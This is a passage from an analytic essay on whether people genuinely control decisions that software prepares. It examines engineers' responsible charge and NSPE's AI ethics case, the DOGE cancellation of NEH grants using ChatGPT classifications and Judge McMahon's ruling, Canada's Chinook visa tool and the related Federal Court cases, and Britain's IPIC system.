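Nugent added that the CFPB would have lost anyway because it had no evidence that the letterhead affected anyone's decision to pay. Weltman had told staff in its training manuals that certain consumers might have paid the firm first for fear of a lawsuit, which gave the CFPB some support. Nugent also pointed out that Cordray, as Ohio's attorney general, had hired the same firm and approved similar letters.

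### Responsible charge

Engineers have a formal standard, called responsible charge, for control over a process. In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who put a seal on the plans they certify. A council reviewing plans for a bridge will rarely repeat all the calculations, so it relies on the seal as a sign that a competent person controlled the work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines responsible charge as "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who do. Reviewing finished drawings does not count if the engineer had no part in developing them. This definition is stricter than McNulty's test, which allows a lawyer to sign a complaint that someone else wrote if the lawyer reviews it carefully and makes proper inquiries.

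North Carolina requires an engineer to have direct control of the work and to use the authority to "review, change, reject or approve" it both while it is under way and at the end, according to *Ethics Program* (2026), a training course from the state's transportation department (NCDOT). Engineers must also know the project's needs and limitations. North Carolina Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* reports that they can now take responsible charge of work by subcontractors as well as employees, and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

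The rule therefore covers the relevant inputs and the power to change the output, but it covers time only by implication. Its requirement to answer questions is useful because an investigator can check afterwards whether the engineer is able to. An engineer can usually explain the thickness of a beam if they chose it, but will probably struggle if they only sealed the drawing.

NSPE's code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans "not prepared under their direction and control". The rule makes sense even when the engineer checks the plans first and they are sound, because finished drawings don't show everything that went into them. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will hold the weight written on the plan without learning that the designer guessed the weight, or skipped a soil test to save money. If she seals the plans, she certifies choices she never had a chance to question. The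 seal also misleads people about how the plans were made, much as Jackson's signature did on a letter about a genuine debt.

### An engineer who used AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which applies the code to particular situations, decided in 1990 that engineers could seal documents produced with computer-aided design, whether they did the work themselves or directed others. In 1998 it considered a CD-ROM that supposedly let engineers design any construction project by pointing and clicking. The advertisement read, "Never designed a highway before? No problem." The board found it unethical for an engineer to offer such services with no experience in the field.

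NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-02) considers the use of generative AI by "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer who had been observing a groundwater site for over a year. A client wanted a report on a contaminant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A was not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to check the drafts had retired. The engineer used AI software for both the report and the plans, including a drafting tool that was new to the market.

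| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | A first draft based on the client's information | Preliminary plans, including layouts and specifications |
| How Engineer A checked it | Compared key facts with journal articles, searched for copied wording and edited the text | Gave the plans a cursory review and adjusted them for the site |
| What the client noticed | A need for minor edits, and prose that seemed to have two authors | Misaligned dimensions, and missing safety features that local regulations required |
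| The board's conclusion | Partly ethical | Unethical, because Engineer A did not maintain responsible charge |

The board had no complaint about how Engineer A checked the report, and considered the report to be under Engineer A's direction and control. But it objected that Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations.

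This is somewhat hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition, since the software wrote the draft and the engineer reviewed it afterwards. The board responded by comparing AI to an engineering intern. An engineer should set the guidelines and constraints for a problem, challenge what the intern or program recommends, and accept a result only after understanding it. Engineer A had at least gathered the information for the report and refined the prompts, but had also supplied the information for the plans, so the main difference between the two jobs was how thoroughly the engineer checked the result. The opinion leaves unclear whether an equally thorough check would have been enough for the plans, or whether the engineer needed to take a larger part in designing them.

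The board reasonably treated the mistakes in the plans as evidence of a poor review, since a careful engineer would probably have noticed missing safety features. But such evidence appears only if the software makes a mistake and someone notices it. If the AI had drawn the plans correctly, Engineer A's review would have been just as careless, and the client would have had no reason to complain.

The client might not have known that AI was involved. The board says in its discussion that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but it concludes that Engineer A had no duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it. The board advises engineers only to consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role.

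### Records and discipline

The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), issued by the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, make engineers fully responsible for their work "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". They also deal more directly with evidence, telling engineers to keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and software inputs and outputs, to demonstrate responsible charge.

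With these records, an investigator could compare the AI's plans with the ones the engineer sealed. If the engineer had added a missing safety valve, that would be strong evidence that she influenced the design. If the two sets were identical, her separate calculations would help to show that she had checked the AI's work, especially if they were dated before she sealed the plans.

NSPE argues in its *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (NSPE, 2023) that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. There is a good case for this, since a developer who leaves a safety rule out of a design program can affect thousands of plans, just as Weltman's lawyers affected thousands of letters by writing the scrubbing criteria. For now, this is only the association's policy, and the engineer who seals the plans is still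 the person a licensing board can discipline.

North Carolina's board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, require further education or make the engineer retake an examination. These powers give engineers a reason to check AI's work, and they stop an engineer from blaming the software for a bad design. But a careless engineer's seal looks the same as a careful one's, so an investigator has to examine the records or question the engineer to find out whether that engineer was ever in responsible charge of the plans.

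## The National Endowment for the Humanities: a signature without power over the outcome

Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), thought some of the grant cancellations sent out under his name in April 2025 were unjustified. Unlike Ralph Gulko, who spent four seconds on the lawsuit against Daniel Bock but could have stopped it, McDonald could not stop them.

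The NEH is a federal agency that pays for work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy, including books, archives and museum exhibitions. Over three days, more than 1,400 grantees received notices ending grants worth over $100 million in total. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), other associations and several grantees sued. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in New York on May 7, gives the fullest account and draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. She found that two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office President Trump created in January 2025, had chosen the grants with some help from ChatGPT and then used McDonald's signature to carry out their decision.

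### Who had the power to cancel a grant

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and gave its chairperson the power to award grants. For almost every application, the chair must first hear from the National Council on the Humanities, whose other 26 members are private citizens with a record in the field. Outside experts and staff assess applications before the council sees them. The chair does not have to follow the council's advice, but chairs have accepted its recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time. A chair who signs at the end of this process relies on other people's work in a way the 1936 Morgan ruling allows.

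The law covers cancelling grants in much less detail. If a grantee substantially fails to do what the money was for, the chair can, among other things, take that into account when considering the grantee's future applications. A federal regulation also lets an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the NEH for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and his examples involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

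None of these rules gave DOGE any power over NEH grants. A presidential order of February 2025 required the head of each agency to review its grants "in consultation with" a DOGE team leader and to end them where the law allowed. Formally, DOGE's staff could advise McDonald, and he could reject their advice. In a dispute over public access to DOGE's records, the government had told the U.S. Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

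### From the staff's ratings to the notices

McMahon's account of how the grants ended begins inside the NEH:

1. Soon after taking office, Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A", depending on how closely it seemed to involve these subjects.
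2. On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met McDonald and Wolfson. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of running grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".
3. Wolfson sent them the staff's ratings the next day.
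4. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters.
5. He merged the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers. The resulting spreadsheet had a yes or no for each grant and a column headed "DEI Rationale", and he gave it to McDonald.
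6. On April 1, McDonald objected to some of the cancellations by email. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his objections.
7. DOGE staff wrote the notices, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and sent them from an email address outside the NEH. Most went out on April 2.

Fox and Cavanaugh did not read any of the grant applications. Fox did not tell ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and he testified that he did not know how it interpreted the term. The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to digitise decaying tapes of its Boston Pops concerts. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI because it shared "valuable cultural heritage". It gave the same label to a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. It also flagged a series of talks about Chinese American veterans, but answered "no" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would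 read literature about war.

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. The wording makes "yes" an easy answer, since almost any humanities project relates in some way to culture or identity. But the ruling describes no test of this explanation. One test would be to give ChatGPT the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question, then count how many answers changed.

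### What ChatGPT contributed

McDonald's signature concealed both the software and the people who used it. They played different parts:

| | Legal power over NEH grants | Part in the cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| NEH staff | To advise the chair | Rated the grants |
| ChatGPT | None | Answered yes or no, and supplied a reason |
| Fox and Cavanaugh | None; they could only advise | Set the criteria, chose the grants and had the notices sent |
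| McDonald | To award grants, and to act against grantees who failed to fulfil their purposes | Objected to some cancellations and let DOGE use his name |

A "yes" from ChatGPT could be enough to end a grant. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into his spreadsheets word for word, and the government could not identify any grant he had spared because he disagreed with its reasoning.

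But a grant without a DEI label was not safe either. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation, and 1,057 of the cancelled grants were marked as DEI. That leaves roughly 420 that DOGE listed for cancellation without the label. Only about 40 grants from President Biden's time in office survived, so the share cancelled was approximately:

1,477 ÷ (1,477 + 40) ≈ 97%

At that rate, ChatGPT's answer is a poor guide to whether a particular grant survived. The date of the award mattered more. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants awarded under Biden, commenting that the unspent money "can presumably be clawed back". If ChatGPT had answered "no" every time, DOGE might well have cancelled most of the same grants. ChatGPT mainly supplied written reasons quickly, which made a near-total cancellation look more like a series of individual judgements.

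The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who said the devil made her do it. McMahon held that the classifications were the government's own because Fox had chosen the tool, the question and the criterion, and the government had acted on the answers. The government is therefore responsible for them, whether or not Fox thought about any particular grant.

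Fox did defend some of ChatGPT's answers when lawyers questioned him later. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. He agreed that the film was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". His answer shows that he shared ChatGPT's approach, but it is weak evidence that he considered the film before cancelling its funding.

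### How much McDonald could see and do

The spreadsheet gave McDonald a short description of each grant and a reason for calling it DEI, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had supplied reasons. This omission mattered because a reader who sees a specific reason beside a grant is likely to assume that a person looked at the grant and came up with the reason. McDonald testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose grants for cancellation.

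When lawyers showed McDonald examples, he disagreed with several of the labels. One project would have digitised African American newspapers from California. Another, which ChatGPT had labelled as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts", would have put old medical books with movable flaps online. McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant. He could therefore notice some bad reasons from the spreadsheet, but he would have needed the application and the experts' reviews to judge whether a project deserved its money.

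He also had little time. On March 31, Fox told him that they needed a plan for the cancellations by the next morning. If McDonald had spent two full working days on the final lists, he would have had about 39 seconds for each grant:

57,600 seconds ÷ 1,477 grants ≈ 39 seconds per grant

More time would not have helped McDonald much, because he lacked the power to change the result. In an April 1 email, he argued that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project if the stated reason showed no connection with DEI. But he then wrote to Fox, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" McDonald's recommendation.

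This is unusually direct evidence about real influence, because McDonald did disagree and DOGE cancelled the grants anyway.

McDonald had no technical permission to override the result either. DOGE staff controlled the lists and sent the notices from their own account, and someone else typed his sign-off, so they did not need him to click or sign anything. He could have refused to let them use his name, which might have made grantees question the notices sooner. Fox seems to have been ready for that. On March 31 he wrote that "we'd prefer that you remain on our side", and asked McDonald to say if he was "no longer interested". Fox also mentioned "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

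McDonald was still the person grantees could hold to account. The notices told them to send urgent questions to his email address, and the associations' lawsuit originally named him as a defendant. In its statement on the ruling, ACLS (2026) mentioned his recent nomination to chair the NEH.

### The government's case that McDonald decided

The government maintained throughout the lawsuit that McDonald had made the final decision, and it had some evidence. He swore that he "was the final decider". He had let his name go on the notices, and his own staff had started rating grants before DOGE arrived. He also described the aim as a "clean slate", saying "we wanted to start afresh". Cavanaugh said that he and Fox "ended up recommending" the final list, and that they had been pushing McDonald to agree on a plan more quickly. They would have had little reason to seek his agreement if it didn't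 matter to them.

However, McDonald could have supported the general policy without having any say over individual grants, and most of the other evidence suggests this. Advisers have no authority to reject the decision-maker's instructions. McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept a grant for new entries in an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others that seemed similar. Wolfson, by then acting chairman himself, admitted that the "it's your decision" email was "hard to reconcile" with the claim that McDonald had the final say.

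Two other NEH officials had blamed DOGE in emails to grantees. The director of research programmes wrote that "this was not an agency decision". The chief information officer wrote that DOGE "did indeed cancel your award", but that staff like him had not realised it was happening. His email is therefore weaker evidence of who made the decision than Cavanaugh's testimony about what he and Fox had done themselves.

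McMahon called McDonald's name on the notices "a fig leaf" and ruled for the grantees by summary judgment, without a trial. A judge can do this only if there is no genuine dispute about the important facts, and is not supposed to weigh one side's evidence against the other's. Sworn testimony from the nominal decision-maker would often be enough to require a trial. McMahon set McDonald's testimony aside because courts need not believe self-serving testimony that the rest of the evidence thoroughly contradicts.

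The House of Lords accepted similar testimony in *Oladehinde*, but nobody had cross-examined the inspectors in that case. Here, the grantees' lawyers questioned McDonald at length and could ask him about an email in which he had said the opposite. Even so, the judge's decision to disregard his testimony without a trial is probably the most vulnerable part of her reasoning about who decided.

### The incomplete record

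The grantees could not prove much of this at first. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, one group alleged in May 2025 that DOGE employees had no legal power to cancel NEH grants. In July, ruling on the group's request for a temporary order, McMahon found that it had not shown this claim was likely to succeed. She suspended the cancellations for some grantees because she thought they would probably win on their free speech claim. At the time, she had no detailed evidence about DOGE's role and did not know about ChatGPT.

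The government later gave her what it said was the administrative record, the set of documents that an agency must produce when someone challenges its decision in court. The record should include everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. None explained how the grants were selected, who had applied the criteria or what they had read, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI.

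An incomplete record can make a formal claim look stronger. If an agency says that its chairman made a decision, its lawyers have a reason to search only the chairman's files, and the documents they find will mostly be his. More seriously, McMahon concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the record to her as complete.

In December 2025 she ordered the government to fill the gaps. The presumption of regularity did little to help the government, because its documents contained no account of the selection.

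### The genuine-reasons rule

McMahon relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the 2019 case about the citizenship question on the census, to explain why she had needed the missing documents. Federal agencies must give reasons for important decisions, and a court judges the reasons an agency gave at the time, not better ones that its lawyers think of later. In the census case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency's reasons must be "genuine justifications" which judges and the public can scrutinise. Without this rule, an agency could give a respectable but false reason and the court would spend its time deciding whether that reason was sound, a kind of review the Supreme Court called an "empty ritual".

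One version of the notice sent to grantees shows why the rule is needed. It stated that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with the terms of the grant agreement. But DOGE had not checked whether any grantees had broken their terms. The notice did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or DOGE. A judge who believed it would have asked whether a chairman may cancel a grant because the grantee broke its terms, a question unrelated to how DOGE chose the grants.

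The rule requires genuine reasons but does not directly require an agency to name the real decision-maker. A court often has to find out who made a decision before it can tell whether the stated reasons were genuine, because the reasons for a decision are those of the people who made it. There was never any doubt about who decided in the census case, but the documents behind the NEH's cancellations led to two people whom the notices did not mention.

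The government produced about 3,700 more documents. The grantees' lawyers also questioned McDonald, Wolfson, Fox and Cavanaugh under oath about how they had made the decisions, which the last of the Morgan cases normally rules out. As in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, much of the useful evidence was in records that the plaintiffs could get only with a judge's help. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes how the associations used this evidence in March to ask for judgment without a trial. The court released some of the material that month, including the staff's ratings and DOGE's review.

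McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were permanently lost. Fox said he had used the app only to coordinate where people were. The associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for the loss. She refused, because the associations had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. The missing messages might have mattered much more if McDonald had not written "it's your decision" in an email.

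### The judgment and the appeal

With the fuller evidence, McMahon reversed her earlier view of the claim about authority and held that the cancellations were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers of the people who made them. Courts allow this kind of claim only in extreme cases, when officials have plainly exceeded their powers and the people affected have no other adequate way to challenge the action. McMahon thought this case was simpler than most because Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants. The President could not grant that power by order, since Congress had given authority over the grants to the chair.

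This is also why delegation could not make the decision valid. Unlike the civil servant in the Carltona case, Fox and Cavanaugh did not work for the person whose power they used. They were part of DOGE's team and were formally employed by another agency, the General Services Administration. McDonald had not delegated his authority to them. They took over the decision without following his instructions, although he remained responsible for it.

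The genuine-reasons rule had helped explain why the court needed more evidence, but McMahon did not base her final judgment on it. The rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear claims about cancelled grants under that Act, so she did not decide those claims.

She did rule that the cancellations violated the Constitution in two other ways. The government punished grantees for views it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection with the Biden administration, and it used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to select projects for cancellation. These rulings do not depend on who made the decision, so the cancellations would still have been unlawful if McDonald had read every application and freely chosen the same grants for the same reasons.

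McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from acting on them, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on July 6, 2026, a day before the deadline. ACLS told grantees that the ruling remained in force during the appeal and urged them to file their reinstatement paperwork by July 13. The associations are separately appealing McMahon's earlier dismissal of their claims about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. If the appeals court decides that she should not have disregarded McDonald's testimony, it could send the case back for a trial on who made the decision and still uphold her constitutional rulings.

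## Immigration officers in Canada and Britain: decisions prepared by software

Judge McMahon could work out who had cancelled the humanities grants because many of the emails and spreadsheets still existed. People refused a Canadian visa seldom have such records. Visa officers often prepare refusals in a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, and the immigration department deletes the tool's working material every day. The applicant has only a letter and a short note, which often begins "I have reviewed the application". Several applicants have argued in court that software had replaced the officer's judgement. Judges have generally responded by asking whether the note gives adequate reasons.

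### What an officer sees in Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps applications in a database called the Global Case Management System (GCMS). An officer working directly in GCMS has to open several screens for each applicant, which is slow in offices with poor internet connections. IRCC employees built Chinook in Microsoft Excel to get round this, and officers have used it since 2018 for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. IRCC's *Processing aids* and the court records describe how it works:

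1. Chinook copies information from GCMS into a spreadsheet and helps to assign applications to officers. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook*, an officer can display up to 1,000 files together.
2. The officer looks at columns showing details such as age and marital status. She can open the applicant's documents at the same time, but the published descriptions mention no step that makes her do so.
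3. She records a decision. If it is a refusal, a notes generator offers ready-made reasons, which she can adapt.
4. Chinook sends the decision and the reasons to GCMS, which keeps them.
5. When she closes the spreadsheet, any working notes she made in it disappear.

Meurrens, in *Chinook*, quotes a government affidavit describing the message officers see when they open the tool. The message warns that Chinook "does not replace reviewing documents" and tells officers to write an individual note if the generated one does not match their reasons. Officers are therefore technically allowed to depart from the template, and they can access the relevant inputs. It is much less clear whether they have time to read them. The law firm BCF (2024) says that officers often have only a few minutes for each application, but gives no measurements.

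IRCC says that Chinook has increased the number of applications some offices process by up to 35 per cent. If an officer used to spend ten minutes on each application, she would now spend about 7.4 (10 ÷ 1.35). She could still read as much as before if Chinook had saved her three minutes of waiting for screens to load. The increase is therefore weak evidence that officers read less.

IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for Parliament, states that "it is always an IRCC officer" who makes the final decision and that officers review "all client-submitted information". The later version, IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), omits "always" and "all" from these sentences. The change may be only editorial, and both versions describe general practice, not any particular file.

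### The separate system that sorts applications

IRCC also has an analytics system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, which people sometimes confuse with Chinook. The magazine Canadian Immigrant (2021) reported that the department began using it for all applications from China in 2018 and tested it in India the same year. For simple, low-risk applications, the system can automatically approve eligibility, which means finding that the applicant meets the conditions for a visa. Officers assess the rest. Mangat (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice*, writes that IRCC's systems now issue some approvals without an officer opening the file.

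Software may approve an application, but any refusal must come from a person, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot. IRCC says Chinook itself contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

The officer still sees information from both systems together, because Chinook displays notes that the analytics tools have added to GCMS. IRCC gives harmless examples, such as a note that the applicant is a child. But officers can also add "risk indicators" to Chinook to warn colleagues about trends such as fraud, and keywords to mark urgent trips such as weddings. An officer who sees a warning beside a name may read that file more sceptically, or read it when she would otherwise have skimmed it.

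### Ocran: a test case without a ruling

Chinook became publicly known through court documents, according to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*. The government chose the case of Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, to seek a judge's confirmation that it could delete the spreadsheets.

Ocran had a place on a business diploma course in Calgary, and her uncle there had agreed to pay. An officer in Shanghai refused her a study permit in December 2020, doubting that she would leave Canada afterwards. In the Federal Court's *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), she argued that the officer had overlooked her parents and sisters in Ghana, had ignored proof of her uncle's savings, and should have given her a chance to respond, but she did not complain about Chinook.

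The government's lawyers themselves asked Justice Andrew Little to decide whether the official record of a case is deficient without the spreadsheet, and they offered an affidavit explaining the tool. According to a request for documents reproduced in IRCC's *A-2021-70080* (2022), the affidavit was by Andie Daponte, who had signed another in a different case a few months earlier. In a later case, a judge relied on an affidavit by Daponte for the government's main point, that everything in the spreadsheet is also in GCMS except the officer's working notes, which are only reminders.

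Little declined to rule because Ocran did not dispute the record or how the officer had prepared the notes, and said the question should wait for a case with "a live dispute on the facts". Christian (2022) wrote in *Canada Study Permit Litigation* that the approval IRCC sought "never came", and the department acknowledges in its 2022 briefing that the court did not rule on the missing records. The case doesn't establish that an officer decided Ocran's application, because nobody had denied that an officer did.

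Little upheld the refusal. He held that the officer had no duty to give Ocran a chance to respond, which left the question of whether the officer's reasons were reasonable. He agreed with Ocran that the officer had not explained why her study plan was unreasonable and had wrongly counted her lack of foreign travel against her, but he thought neither fault was serious enough to overturn the decision. The officer's note on her finances contained no figures. Little worked out that two years of study would cost about $58,000, while her uncle had about $25,000 in cash and the rest in an investment account that was harder to draw on. He wrote that the officer "must have considered the cost". The officer may have done so, but the calculation in the judgment is Little's, and he could have made it whether or not the officer had looked at the uncle's bank statements.

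### Haghshenas: an officer decided, so the software was irrelevant

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, wanted to start a business installing lifts and escalators in British Columbia. An officer in Ankara refused him a work permit in March 2022. Unlike Ocran, Haghshenas challenged the use of the software directly. He alleged that the decision was based on artificial intelligence "generated by Microsoft" in the form of Chinook, and that no such decision could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

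In the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Henry Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had "assembled" some of the input, though IRCC says this is not true of Chinook. But he considered this irrelevant, because a court must decide from the record whether the decision is reasonable. To do otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance".

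Brown did not say which evidence showed that an officer had decided, and the judgment describes no affidavit on the point. The best evidence was probably the officer's note. According to the note, the business plan offered an engineer less than the province's average salary, forecast first-year profits of more than $540,000 without naming any clients, and left out the cost of a warehouse. A ready-made refusal reason could not contain these details, so somebody had very likely read the plan.

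His rule is much broader than the facts required. It would apply equally to an applicant whose note contained only stock phrases. The rule assumes that an officer made the decision, but such an applicant would want to challenge that assumption, and evidence of how the officer used the software might be the only way to do it. IRCC's 2024 briefing cites the judgment as confirming that an officer's use of Chinook "is irrelevant". Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the judgment more narrowly, as rejecting only general objections to the tool. On their reading, an applicant can still succeed by connecting Chinook to a specific mistake.

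### Mehrara and the deleted records

The Federal Court examined Chinook most thoroughly in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a chemical engineering background, had applied to study management in Canada so that she could run a production workshop. The officer wrote that she did not see "a logical progression" in this plan. Mehrara's lawyers filed 1,105 pages about Chinook and related tools, questioned the officer under oath, and calculated how little time the officer could have spent on the application.

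Mehrara's lawyers also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that the officer had considered all the evidence. Canadian judges presume this until the applicant shows otherwise, much as American courts presume that officials act properly. The lawyers argued that a tool that summarises applications makes officers more likely to skip the originals.

Justice Michael Battista kept the presumption. He called the time estimate, which the government disputed, an untested assumption, and found no sign that the tool had limited the officer's freedom to decide. But he set the refusal aside because Mehrara had explained in detail how the course would help her business and the officer had not said why she was unconvinced. He wrote that an applicant can prove that an officer overlooked important evidence by showing that the reasons do not discuss it, even without the whole file.

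He also held that the government did not have to produce the officer's working notes. He wrote that the notes were evidence of her thinking, but that thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the reasons are adequate. Out of respect for government agencies, the U.S. Supreme Court in the last Morgan case barred lawyers from probing an official's thinking. Battista instead reasoned that if a court reviews only the reasons, what the officer thought along the way hardly matters.

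Battista warned that deleting all the tool's material every day "may not reflect best practice", especially where an application carries a risk indicator. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, but if it had contained one, the officer's notes might have been the only evidence of how much weight she gave it. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such tools, and suggests that critics turn to access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

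### The cases of 2025 and 2026

Later applicants looked for evidence in GCMS itself. Imran Ilyas, a Pakistani businessman, noticed that three entries from the day of his refusal had the same time, 4:47:48 pm, and argued that Chinook had probably decided the case without a human being. In *Ilyas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), Justice Darren Thorne of the Federal Court found no evidence for this and pointed out that the entries included an officer's identification number. Ana Karen Juarez Lopez, a Mexican refused a permit to study fitness training, also relied on matching times. In *Juarez Lopez v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), Justice Sébastien Grammond of the same court said that the matching times did not show how long the officer had spent on her application, or that the officer "did not really make the decision".

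Both judges were right about the times. Chinook sends the decision and the reasons to GCMS after the officer has finished, and the times record when they arrived, so they would be expected to match whether she read for an hour or a few seconds. The log used against Ralph Gulko, the debt-collection lawyer, was far more useful because it recorded how long he had a file open.

Ilyas won anyway, because the officer said only that his business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated", and Thorne could not tell why the officer had concluded this. The government's lawyers suggested that Ilyas should have supplied an itinerary, but Thorne refused to adopt a reason the officer had not given. Juarez Lopez lost because her officer had said that the diploma did not fit her two degrees and her career, and because her own explanation was vague.

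The court has taken the same approach in 2026. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* describes another ruling that the minister's lawyers cannot fill gaps in an officer's reasons. Yazdani (2026), in *The Federal Court’s dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, reports a ruling that rejected a claim of "mass refusal". In July, Karas and Asadi called the approach "cautious and conventional". Applicants must still prove that software affected their case, and Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that they often cannot get the information they need to do so.

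IRCC now sends officers' decision notes with refusal letters, under a policy described in its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Applicants can see sooner whether the reasons make sense, but these final notes do not record what the officer read.

### What a review of the reasons can prove

The Canadian approach has an advantage for applicants. Mehrara and Ilyas only had to compare the reasons with their own applications, and each won a fresh decision by a different officer. They did not have to prove how an internal government tool worked or what an officer was thinking. The approach protects people from a bad explanation whether an officer, a template or a program wrote it.

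But the result depends on the explanation alone:

| | Reasons deal with the main evidence | Reasons ignore the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officer read the file | Refusal stands | Court sets it aside |
| Officer did not read the file | Refusal stands | Court sets it aside |

The two rows are the same, so a court's decision to uphold a refusal does not establish that the officer read anything. A court may also overturn a refusal by an officer who read the file carefully but wrote a poor note at the end of a long day. The method also helps only people who sue, and *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025) describes the cost of going to court as prohibitive for many.

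Reasons can still be evidence of who decided if they contain details that are hard to produce without reading the file. The note about Haghshenas's warehouse contains such details, but the note about Ilyas's business does not. This test worked fairly well when officers who hadn't read the file had only stock phrases to draw on. It is much less reliable when software can summarise an application, because an officer can then cite the warehouse without having seen the business plan. IRCC already uses artificial intelligence for "generating officer summaries", according to New Canadian Media's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle*.

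In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal letter said that her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the letter listed those duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and programming. Adé had never done any of these things or claimed to have done them. The letter disclosed the use of generative AI and said that an officer had verified all the generated content. It also said that the AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

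Anyone who had compared those duties with Adé's application would have noticed the mistake, so the statement about verification is hard to believe in her case. Her lawyer thinks the AI invented the duties. Someone could also have mixed up two files, in which case the software was not at fault, but the officer still missed the mistake. IRCC reopened the application after the lawyer complained. She was fortunate, in a way, that the error was so absurd, because the letter would have looked like an ordinary refusal if the summary had merely left out her most relevant duty.

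### IPIC: accepting takes a click, rejecting takes an explanation

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend what officials should do about people who may face immigration enforcement, including removal from the country. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained redacted manuals and impact assessments after a year-long freedom of information dispute. The Guardian reported on them in November 2024.

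According to the newspaper's account of the training manuals, an official who rejects a recommendation must tick boxes about the reasons and write an explanation. An official who accepts one clicks a button and confirms that other Home Office systems are up to date, but doesn't have to explain the decision.

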